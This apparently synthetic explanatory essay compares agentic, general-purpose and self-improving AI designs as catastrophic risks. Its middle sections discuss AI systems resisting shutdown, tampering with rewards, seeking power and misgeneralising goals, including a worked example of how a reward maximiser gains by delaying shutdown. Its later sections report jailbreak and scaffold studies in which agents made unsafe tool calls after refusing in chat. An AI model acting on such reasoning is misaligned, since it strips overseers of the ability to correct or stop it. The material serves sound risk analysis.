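# Which kinds of AI system are most dangerous: agentic, general-purpose and self-improving designs compared

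## What do the three properties mean, and how can danger be compared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from the software that steers a robot vacuum cleaner to language models that write code, browse the web and send messages for hours without supervision. Some researchers think AI could cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about which designs deserve the most worry. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a catastrophe as widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order.

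The argument over which AI systems are most dangerous is mostly about three properties. Autonomy is how far a system chooses and carries out actions without a human approving each step. Generality is the range of tasks and fields in which a system is competent. Self-improvement is when a system becomes more capable by changing its own weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its code or the software around it, or helps to build a more capable successor. Some writers consider one of these properties the most dangerous, while others blame a combination, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre does with his "triple intersection" of high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

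### Matters of degree

Few people would call a thermostat autonomous, even though it switches the heating on and off by itself, because its designers fixed every response in advance. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) accordingly puts simple controllers and if-then rules at the bottom of its four-level autonomy scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades autonomy from A.0, where a system acts only as its principal (the person or body it works for) dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight. A Waymo driverless taxi is graded A.4 because it picks routes and reacts to obstacles by itself but may call on remote human help in unusual cases.

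The word "agent" usually means a system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on its surroundings, for example through software tools, but Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds no standard definition. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires a language model to direct its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent follow earlier work in treating "agenticness" as a matter of degree along five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and coherence over time. The learning dimension overlaps with self-improvement.

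For generality, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a scale from G.0 to G.5. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, gets G.1 because its skill does not carry over even to closely related games. The Waymo car gets G.2 for the bundle of tasks that make up driving. ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot that could translate, advise and write code, gets G.3, and G.5 would mean the whole range of human cognitive tasks. (The chatbots in these ratings are old by now. The gradations do not depend on them.)

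Breadth differs from excellence. AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level and can do nothing else, whereas ChatGPT-3.5 could do many things but did a good number of them badly. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats a system's scope separately from the highest skill it can reach within that scope. Other definitions combine the two. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators should measure generality instead of "intelligence", and defines generality as both breadth and reliability of performance. This definition makes generality easier to measure, but it also means a system can become more "general" by getting better at what it already did.

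A phone keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary is a mild case of self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a three-level classification of self-improvement that Yampolskiy published in 2015. The lowest level is self-modification, as in a polymorphic virus, which rewrites its own code without necessarily getting better at anything. The second is weak recursive self-improvement, in which a program improves its performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. An example is neural architecture search, which automatically looks for better network designs. The highest level is strong recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to improve and each gain makes the next one easier. According to the paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached this level.

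### One model, many systems

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) defines a general-purpose AI model as a model that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks, and a general-purpose AI system as anything that includes such a model as a component. ChatGPT is a system because it combines a language model with other components, such as a content filter. Legal definitions of the two terms vary.

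Suppose a company puts a language model behind a chat window. A person types a question, the model produces text, and nothing further happens unless the person acts on it. Now suppose the company puts the same model inside a scaffold, which is software that supplies memory and tools and runs the model in a loop. The scaffold gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model produces text naming a tool and what to do with it. The scaffold runs that command, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again, repeating this until the task is complete or some limit stops it. The scaffold has turned a passive system, one that only answers when asked, into an agent without changing the model's weights.

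Loops of this kind are ordinary. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) points to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open testing framework, which includes one and lets a model run shell commands and Python code in a sealed-off computing environment.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that the profile of a single underlying model can vary hugely with its environment and scaffold. Even a system that can only chat has some influence, because people act on what they read. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats text as a channel of indirect influence when people rely on it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also account for this influence, using a separate scale for efficacy, meaning causal effect on the world, which runs from E.0 to E.5. They rate ChatGPT-3.5, with no tools, at E.2 and AlphaGo, which is confined to a game board, at E.1.

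Self-improvement, too, can happen in the model or around it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) sorts existing methods by whether they update the model itself or the scaffold, which includes its prompts, memory and tools. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes an example of each. In SEAL, a model generates material used to update its own parameters. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent tries to modify itself, and an evaluation determines whether the new version enters an archive from which later versions can be built. A safety test that looks only at the weights would miss a change to the scaffold, though how much it would miss is less clear. *Audit the Scaffold* assumes, as part of a mathematical argument, that rewriting a scaffold can widen the range of programs a system produces without changing any weights, but it does not measure this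 effect.

### Two autonomy scales and what sits at the top

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 4, as part of a scheme for deciding who should have access to which AI systems. Gipiškis and colleagues adapt a six-level scale from earlier research. The table lists both scales starting with the lowest level, but levels in the same row are not equivalent.

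| Position | Toh and Jain | Gipiškis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Responds only to direct prompts | Deterministic: same input, same output, by a process the supervisor can observe |
| Second | Uses tools within a single turn, with human confirmation | Non-transparent: the supervisor cannot observe that process |
| Third | Carries out multi-step plans, with human checkpoints | Indeterministic: the same input can give different outputs |
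| Fourth | Operates for long periods with delegated authority over external actions | Adaptable: learns during operation |
| Fifth | Can acquire resources, spawn sub-agents or modify its own deployment | Cooperative: adjusts how it interacts with its environment with the aid of people or other AI systems |
| Sixth | (none) | Autopoietic: modifies or replicates itself |

The scales measure different things. Toh and Jain's lower rungs measure permission, meaning how much a human has delegated and how often that human checks. Gipiškis and colleagues define autonomy as the ability to perform long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing human supervision or correction, and they grade supervision separately. On their ladder, every level above the second is transparent by definition, so a language-model agent that is both opaque and unpredictable doesn't fit any level exactly.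 The levels are ordered by claimed risk. Each is supposed to carry the dangers of those below it and add its own, with reward tampering first appearing at the adaptable level and self-replication at the top.

The top levels of the two scales are nevertheless nearly the same. A system at the top of Toh and Jain's scale can modify its own deployment, and one at the top of the other can modify or copy itself. Anyone who uses either scale and reports that the most autonomous systems are the most dangerous has therefore already counted some self-modification as autonomy. Williams and Yampolskiy go further by including in their highest level artificial general intelligence that seeks to sustain and improve itself, which combines autonomy, generality and self-improvement in a single level. A scale can avoid this overlap, however. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define their top level purely by the absence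 of oversight or control, so a system could in principle reach it without changing its own code. That kind of definition is better for working out what each property adds.

### The trouble with capability

A fourth variable, capability, can spoil any such comparison. Capability is what a system can do, whether or not it does it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition, by which a system has the capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

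Propensity is what a system tends to do when it has the choice, and an affordance is an action that its tools, permissions and connections allow. A model might be able to find a flaw in a bank's software (capability), almost never look for one unasked (propensity), and have no connection to the bank (affordance). Each could change while the other two stayed the same.

Some experimental evidence supports treating propensity separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports new tests for four tendencies: preferring red or blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on matters outside one's knowledge. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in these tendencies led to predictable differences in task performance, and forecasts of performance improved when they included propensities. These traits are mild, and the result does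 not establish that anyone can measure a tendency to resist shutdown in the same way. A model's propensities can also change. The procedure in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) moves a system along each dimension by changing its standing instructions.

Affordances matter because they affect how much of its capability a system can use. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes capability as a ceiling, and how close a system gets to it depends partly on what its operators allow it to do. Operators can therefore lower the risk without changing the model, for example by removing its internet access. But affordances are not fully independent of capability. The *Playbook* also warns that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances.

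The confounding problem shows up in the published profiles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools above ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, efficacy and the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and level with it on generality. If the Claude system proved more dangerous, it would be hard to tell which of these differences was responsible. It has tools, but it also uses a better model, which would give a criminal better help even through a chat window. *The AI risk repository* (2024) notes that people can use dangerous capabilities against others, and that an AI system can use them in pursuit of its own goals to deceive people, gain resources or evade shutdown. Greater capability can therefore make both passive systems and agents more dangerous, so anyone who compares last year's chatbot with this year's agent will attribute to autonomy harm that a more capable chatbot might also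 have made possible.

The effect of autonomy can be tested fairly cleanly by running the same model with and without a scaffold, or with and without human approval of each step. Toh and Jain assert, as a premise of their scheme, that the degree of autonomy can make one system far riskier than another that is no less capable, and this kind of experiment could test that claim. Generality is harder to test because it requires comparing a broad system with a narrow one of equal skill in the field that matters, and such pairs are scarce. The method doesn't work for self-improvement, because a rise in capability is part of the definition. It is more useful to compare a system that reached a given level of capability through its own changes with one that people developed to the same level in the ordinary way. The two could differ in how quickly they reached that level, or in how well anyone understands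 the result.

### Four routes to harm

There is no agreed list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Chin reviews existing overviews and finds their groupings fairly subjective. One overview lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, while another lists malicious use, racing between developers, organisational failures and rogue AI. Most of these risks fit under four headings.

- Misuse: a person sets out to do harm and an AI system helps, for instance with a biological weapon.
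- Accident: nobody intends harm, and a system fails or interacts badly with others. Gipiškis and colleagues cite the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, caused partly by trading algorithms that were each working as intended.
- Loss of control: people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Chin treats a sudden and a gradual form as separate risks.
- Slow change in society: harm accumulates with no single failure to point to, as when automation causes mass unemployment and the unemployment brings political breakdown.

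The boundaries between these routes to danger are blurry. Gradual loss of control, in particular, is hard to tell from a society that has slowly handed its decisions to machines. The division is still useful because a property can matter a great deal on one route and hardly at all on another. In Chin's description of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, a person acts deliberately with the help of a capable model, and the model doesn't need to act by itself, whereas loss of control is hard to imagine without some autonomy. A ranking of designs by misuse risk may therefore differ from a ranking by risk of loss of control.

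### Likelihood, severity and what a ranking ranks

Gipiškis and colleagues define risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them.

In an invented example, one kind of AI system has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a billion.

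- Accident: 1/100 × 1,000 = 10 expected deaths a year.
- Disaster: 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year.

The accident is 10,000 times as likely as the disaster, but the disaster is 100 times as great a risk. If the odds stayed constant for a century, the accident would have about a 63% chance of happening at least once, and the disaster about 1 chance in 10,000. People who judged by experience would therefore be more afraid of the less dangerous system.

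This limits what we can learn from records of past incidents. Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in only eight. The count suggests that accidents are far more common than misuse. But it is very weak evidence about which is more likely to kill millions, since the malicious cases included pranks on chatbots, a cryptocurrency theft and edit wars between Wikipedia bots.

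A weakness of expected harm is that it relies on a guessed probability when the event has never happened, and any error in the guess carries over to the result. If the true chance of the billion-death disaster were 1 in 100 million a year, its expected toll would fall to 10 deaths a year, the same as the accident's. If the chance were any lower, the accident would have the higher expected toll. Careful people can easily differ by a factor of 100 when estimating the chance of something unprecedented, and much of the disagreement over dangerous designs is of this kind.

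Severity is uncertain too. Williams and Yampolskiy estimate the most damage a malicious person could do with whatever an AI system controls. They treat this as an upper limit, since an accident will almost always do much less. The limit depends on which safeguards one expects to hold. They imagine three analysts assessing a component that controls cooling in a nuclear plant. One puts the maximum at a lost day's work, another fears damage to the reactor core, and a third foresees a meltdown that harms millions. Their estimate for a Roomba, the household cleaning robot, was a few hundred dollars, but they later had to add a footnote about a similar robot that got tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed paramedics to get free.

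"Most dangerous" can mean most likely to do harm, worst if things go wrong, or worst on average, and which of the two invented systems is more dangerous depends on the meaning chosen. The phrase can also refer to a single system or to all the copies in use, which matters when one design runs in a laboratory and another on a hundred million phones. Some people would count more than deaths. Chin treats existential risk, which threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as a special class of catastrophic risk. Anyone who cares about that potential for its own sake will consider a small chance of extinction worse than a larger chance of almost anything else.

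## Why would autonomy make an AI system more dangerous?

Autonomy lets a system act on a mistake before anyone can notice it. For example, a company might ask an AI system to shrink its backlog of customer complaints. A chatbot might suggest closing every complaint more than a month old, and a manager would see that this helps no customer and ignore the suggestion. An agent with access to the complaints database could close 4,000 complaints before the manager knew about it.

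The company can reopen the complaints, so this is a nuisance. The fear of catastrophe comes from a longer version of the story, in which the system is far more capable and also resists correction:

1. People give a system a goal, or it learns one in training.
2. The goal differs from what they meant.
3. The system makes plans that serve the goal it has, and carries them out.
4. Most such plans go better if the system keeps running, keeps its goal and gains resources, so it works against attempts to correct it.
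5. No human checkpoint stops it.

A passive AI system can also have a wrong goal, but an autonomous one can carry out its plan without going through a person who might have blocked it.

For this argument, a system has a goal if it selects actions by how well they lead to some result, even if it has no conscious wishes. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that philosophers usually explain agency through mental states such as beliefs and desires, and that nobody has established that AI agents have any.

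### How a goal goes wrong

One danger is that an autonomous system's goal may be misspecified. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, define a misspecified goal as one with more than one interpretation, so that a system may pursue it in a way nobody intended. They compare the problem to the difficulty of writing laws without loopholes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives some small examples. Researchers rewarded one agent for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low, and it learned to put a bucket over its own head. They wanted another to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand the red brick on end.

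Misgeneralisation can happen even when people specify the goal perfectly. The system learns a different goal that produces the right behaviour in training and safety tests, and the difference appears only later. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also learned the goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

Thorstad accepts these examples but doubts that such errors grow into catastrophes. Many of the agents were very simple, and a model trained on text from nearly every field of human knowledge understands what people mean much better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gave tumours to everyone alive so that it could run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older chatbot, and it refused on moral grounds.

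That test shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan, but it is weak evidence of what an agent will tend to do over thousands of steps in pursuit of a result. Thorstad's broader claim is harder to dismiss: wider training should narrow the range of errors, and no known case of misgeneralisation comes close to the kind that would disempower humanity. Bengio and colleagues expect the reverse, citing experiments which suggest that current systems become more prone to misalignment and deception as developers train them with more computing power.

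### Tampering with the reward

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a numerical reward strengthens the behaviour that earned it. In reward tampering, the agent gains control of whatever produces that number. Bengio and colleagues, citing a 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, state that the optimal strategy for maximising reward, if feasible, is to combine tampering with self-preservation.

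An invented example shows why tampering with reward and resisting shutdown go together. Suppose a system can earn at most 1 point of reward a minute, and honest work earns 0.8. Over 1,000 minutes, honest work yields 800 points and undisturbed tampering yields 1,000. If the staff notice after 500 minutes and switch the system off, tampering yields only 500. Tampering therefore yields more than honest work only if the system can delay the shutdown until after minute 800, and a system that maximises only reward has a reason to try.

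This argument depends heavily on two conditions. The first is that tampering is possible, and the attempts that Bengio and colleagues mention, by one developer's model, failed. The second is that the system is a reward maximiser. Training by reward does not guarantee this, just as a child who got sweets for tidying up may become a tidy adult with no interest in sweets. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Alexander Turner, the lead author of the best-known theorems about power-seeking, has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward.

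### Why so many goals would favour staying on

Even without tampering, a system might resist shutdown because shutdown would get in the way of its goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) traces this idea mainly to Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012). They argued that certain goals are useful for achieving almost any other goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence. These goals usually include survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, self-improvement and acquiring resources. In Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Bostrom added the orthogonality thesis, which says that an agent of any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a system's goals humane.

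This would apply to correcting the complaints agent, for example. Switching it off or rewriting its goal so that only satisfied customers count would both set back its current goal, because the agent would close no more complaints in the first case and fewer in the second.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun denies that intelligence brings a drive for self-preservation. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites him and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador for the view that these fears may come from treating machines as if they were people. One point in favour of this view is that animals fear death because evolution favoured those that avoided it, and software has no such history. But Omohundro and Bostrom's argument does not rely on an instinct. The coffee robot could be indifferent to its own existence and still avoid the off switch, because it could not provide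 coffee once it was off. Language models might also acquire such an instinct, since they learn by imitating people. Bengio and colleagues warn that even ordinary human self-preservation would be a serious danger in a generalist agent with superhuman capabilities.

LeCun's objection does defeat the cruder claim that any intelligent system will try to survive, because a system with no goals about the world has no reason to avoid being shut down.

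### Counting goals

Turner and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form. An example simpler than any of theirs shows the main idea. A system will end up permanently in one of four outcomes. It reaches A by letting its operators shut it down, and it can reach B, C or D only by staying on. We know nothing about its goal, so we treat each outcome as equally likely to be its favourite. Staying on is then best for three goals in four, even though none of the goals is about survival.

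The theorem uses a more general condition than "equally likely". Any four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, and an outcome that involves staying on gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues say that an action "tends to" be optimal if it is optimal in at least as many assignments as the alternative, whatever the starting rewards. They prove that, for agents maximising their long-run average reward, any single outcome the agent can settle into tends to be optimal less often than all the others combined. Shutdown is one such outcome, and the agent can't leave it, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one final screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of possible situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even if they are nothing like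 the game's actual scoring.

They also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Roughly, a state's power is the best result an agent could get from there, averaged across possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, because the agent can get only the one reward there, which averages 1/2. If the agent can choose between two places to settle, the state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

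The proofs cover agents that act optimally in worlds with a finite number of states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that designers usually try to choose good rewards. They expect the main conclusions to carry over, but they don't formally show when a power-seeking agent would take power from others. Later work is closer to trained systems. *The Veto Variable* describes a 2023 paper in which Krakovna and Kramar argue that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it has learned some goal compatible with its training. According to *The Veto Variable*, whether today's leading models treat shutdown as undesirable is still an open empirical question.

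### Real goals are not random

Thorstad objects that counting possible goals is little help in predicting which goal a particular system will have. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more ways to rearrange his values into a criminal's, but it hardly changes how likely he was to become a criminal, because upbringing, like training, doesn't shuffle values at random.

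Thorstad also argues that the count depends on how we divide up the outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the toy case, suppose outcome A becomes nine slightly different ways of counting sheep in Dreamland. There are now 12 outcomes, and staying on is best for only three goals in 12. If the theorem predicts behaviour, we can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, which seems too easy. If a clever agent would treat the nine states as much the same, counting states is not a good guide to what it would do.

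A defender could reply that the count reflects something real, because a running system can change the world in many ways that matter to somebody and one that is switched off cannot. The reply is fair, but it requires an assumption about which differences goals depend on, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and still finds little support for Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. In a one-off choice between two acts, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, it is biased towards those that leave less to chance, but the bias can be slight. In one example, the chances that the agent prefers each of the three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow finds two more biases, towards keeping one's present desires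 and towards acts that allow more choices later. In a particular decision these may favour survival or gaining resources, but they are not the same as a general bias towards either.

The result about one-off choices should not trouble defenders of instrumental convergence much, since money and survival are useful for what they let an agent do later. The bias towards more choices is closer to the toy case, where staying on leads to a choice of three outcomes. But Gallow's agent may also care about how it reaches an outcome. A system that exists to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to seize resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards keeping one's goals, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require it.

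### How much power, and at what price?

Something can be useful to have and still not worth pursuing. Gallow, for example, could achieve many things as a billionaire but isn't trying to become one, because the effort would outweigh the benefits. Thorstad adds that people who would like more money mostly don't rob banks, since they care about other things. Anyone arguing that AI agents will cause a catastrophe has to show that they would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries: a state may seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it cares somewhat about the welfare of people elsewhere.

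Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose an option that strictly enlarges the set of results it can bring about. Real options rarely line up so neatly, though. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can do one of two things:

- Rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely.
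- Raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

Suppose an agent can either rule out one of four outcomes or raise the chance of one to 1/2, with the remaining outcomes equally likely in both cases. If the agent hates one outcome and likes the rest equally, it should rule out the one it hates, because raising the chance of another would still leave a 1/6 chance of the bad one. If it likes only one outcome, it should raise that outcome's chance to 1/2, because ruling out a different one would raise it only to 1/3. Neither option gives the agent more power in a sense that would let us predict its choice without knowing its goal.

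The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such power would help with nearly every goal, so Tarsney expects it to tempt most agents unless they would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it or their prospects are already very good. In a world like the present one, where nobody can get close to such power and trying is risky, instrumental convergence may have little predictive value. Tarsney does not claim that real AI goals are random, but notes that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

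The argument is therefore strongest for agents that are both very capable and free to act, and weak for a less capable agent with few permissions. Operators can restrict an agent's freedom to act. Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting how far ahead a system can plan and what it can affect, and using a non-agentic system they call Scientist AI to check an agent's proposed actions.

### Harm without a hostile goal

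An agent can do a lot of damage by making mistakes, even when it is pursuing the goal its users intended. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error, but only about a 37% chance of completing 100. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never notices its own, so the real figures may be better, but they may also be worse, because one wrong assumption can ruin every later step that relies on it. A person who checked the work every ten steps and caught every error would limit the damage to what the agent could do in ten steps.

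An agent's speed makes its actions harder to check. An agent that takes one action a second takes 3,600 between hourly checks, and a trading system may take far more. Some actions are also irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file or publishing someone's medical records. Mitchell and colleagues warn that steps that each look safe can combine to cause harm. They also warn that an agent that operates a computer the way a person does can delete files or spend money without setting off any alarm.

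In 1980, computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the mistake. A system with authority to launch could have started a war because of a computer fault. But this is a single case in which a human check worked, and everyone was paying attention, whereas someone who has to approve hundreds of routine actions a day will probably stop reading them.

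### Which risks and benefits rise together

Mitchell and colleagues sort AI agents into five levels. At the first, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. The model chooses between paths at the second level, selects tools at the third, decides whether to continue at the fourth, and writes and runs new code at the fifth. They call the fifth level "fully autonomous" and argue that nobody should build such agents. In their text, they limit the term to code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels omits this limit. By the table's wording, a coding agent in a sealed test environment would already qualify.

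They then consider 14 values. They judge that risk rises with autonomy for nine of these: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness. They worry most about safety because people could die. For the other five, they find that autonomy brings both risks and opportunities.

| Value | What could get worse | What could get better |
|---|---|---|
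| Assistiveness | Job losses and over-reliance | Help with more tasks, with less guidance |
| Efficiency | Time spent tracing and fixing chains of errors | More work done, if the system is accurate |
| Equity | Job losses as agents come to resemble workers | Fairer participation, for example in meetings |
| Relevance | Stronger prejudices and echo chambers | Information that suits each user |
| Sustainability | Carbon emissions and water use | New approaches to environmental problems |

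Mitchell and colleagues help separate the risks of autonomy from those of the underlying model by marking some risks as inherent, meaning that they come from the model and exist at every level of autonomy. For example, a language model invents facts even in a chat window. In an agent, an invented fact may determine which tool the agent uses, and the error then carries over into later steps.

But Mitchell and colleagues did not measure these risks. They collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, sorted them by value, and judged how each would change with autonomy. They did not estimate the size of the changes, so a count of nine rising risks and five mixed ones can't show whether an agent does more harm than good. The values also overlap, since a privacy breach can be a failure of security and trust too. Some of the markings are debatable.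 Humanlikeness is marked as a rising risk, for example, but the only explanation given is that agents at every level of autonomy carry it.

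## What have AI agents done in tests and in use?

The clearest evidence of what autonomy adds comes from giving the same model the same requests as a chatbot and as an agent. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared five models this way, all with weights that anyone can download. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each in matched chat and agent versions. The model could only write a reply in the chat version, but in the agent version it also had tools, such as one for placing trades and one for changing a student's grade. They used twenty fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it left out a required approval.

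In chat, the models refused 44% to 76% of the requests. With tools, they made unsafe calls on 10% to 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, making unsafe calls on about 150 of the roughly 289 requests it had refused.

This measure can exaggerate the effect of tools because it counts changes in only one direction. Suppose a model refuses half of all harmful requests at random, whether or not it has tools. As an agent, it would comply with half the requests it had refused in chat, even though the tools made no difference. The overall rates avoid this problem.

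| Model | Did not refuse in chat | Made an unsafe call with tools | Made an unsafe call after refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.7% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 36.7% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 33.3% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

Only Qwen and Llama made unsafe calls more often than they failed to refuse in chat, and for Llama the gap is small. The comparison is rough, because a chat reply can be harmless without being a refusal, and some models hardly use tools. Command R called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. The requests were also worded differently, since the agent versions named particular tools. These results are therefore weak evidence that tools make models more compliant in general, but better evidence that a refusal in chat does not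 predict what the same model will do with tools.

A model can refuse a request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call. Cartagena (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found cases of this in all six models tested. There were 219 such cases even when the models' standing instructions stressed safety. The wording of those instructions changed the share of safe tool calls by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive.

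### Search engines and chemistry software

Even tools that only look things up can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five small models access to Wikipedia or the open web and measured how often they refused such requests. On one set, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% without retrieval and 85% to 89% with it. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate fell from 96% to 55% with one of the web agents. The quality and amount of the retrieved text made little difference, which suggests that having any outside text in the prompt was enough to weaken refusals.

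Yu and colleagues also conclude that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than "uncensored" versions of those models, which have been altered to remove the tendency to refuse. Their refusal figures support this only for questions that test for social bias. On both sets of harmful requests, every agent still refused more often than the uncensored version of the same model. Adding safety reminders to the prompt often reversed much of the drop in refusals, though Yu and colleagues describe the reminders as a failure. For example, Llama refused 98% of one set of harmful requests without Wikipedia access, 86% with it, and 97% once the reminder was added.

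These models are old and small, but the effect also appeared in a newer one. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four much newer GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, with and without five scaffolds built for scientific work. They tried each request three times and counted it as a success for the attacker if any reply was harmful. GPT-5.2 gave harmful help with one of the 50 requests on its own and with 36 in a scaffold called DrugAgent.

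The table shows the change in percentage points when each scaffold was added. "Direct" means the request was put plainly. "Adaptive" means an attacking program kept rephrasing the request based on the model's earlier answers.

| Scaffold | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-6-Luna, direct | GPT-5.2, adaptive | GPT-6-Luna, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | −2 | −20 | +22 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | 0 | +20 | +24 |
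| Biomni | +22 | 0 | +20 | +26 |
| STELLA | 0 | −2 | +6 | +28 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | 0 | +2 | +6 |

Lee and colleagues found that no scaffold made GPT-6-Luna more compliant with direct requests, but scaffolds did make it more vulnerable to an adaptive attack. The attack worked on only 2% of requests against the model alone and on 8% to 30% in a scaffold. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% to between 38% and 60%. At least for these models, the scaffold created a weakness that a test of the chatbot would have missed almost entirely.

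The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because language models judged which answers were harmful, and because Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once due to its cost. They say that future work should have experts check whether the answers are correct. Scaffolds can also make attacks less successful. CACTUS cut the adaptive attack's success rate against GPT-5.2 from 56% to 36%.

### Why might a scaffold weaken refusals?

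One explanation is that developers mostly train models to refuse in text, and this training carries over imperfectly to tool calls. Gupta and colleagues looked for signs of this inside their five models. A model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers, and by comparing these lists for harmful and harmless requests, they found a pattern associated with refusal. The pattern was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. In all five, a weaker pattern predicted an unsafe call. Given one safe and one unsafe run, picking the one with the weaker pattern would identify the unsafe run about 76% to 86% of the time.

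But something else must be involved. Restoring the pattern to its chat level prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then called no tool at all. Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* that web agents differ from chatbots in so many ways that an overall success rate can't identify the cause, and they propose testing the components one by one. Lee and colleagues don't know which part of their scaffolds was responsible either. It could be the instructions, the extra context, the repeated calls to the model or the tools.

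Whether autonomy is to blame depends on what weakened the refusals. If a long prompt full of search results is enough to weaken them, a passive system that reads documents could have the same flaw, although it could describe the harm but not carry it out.

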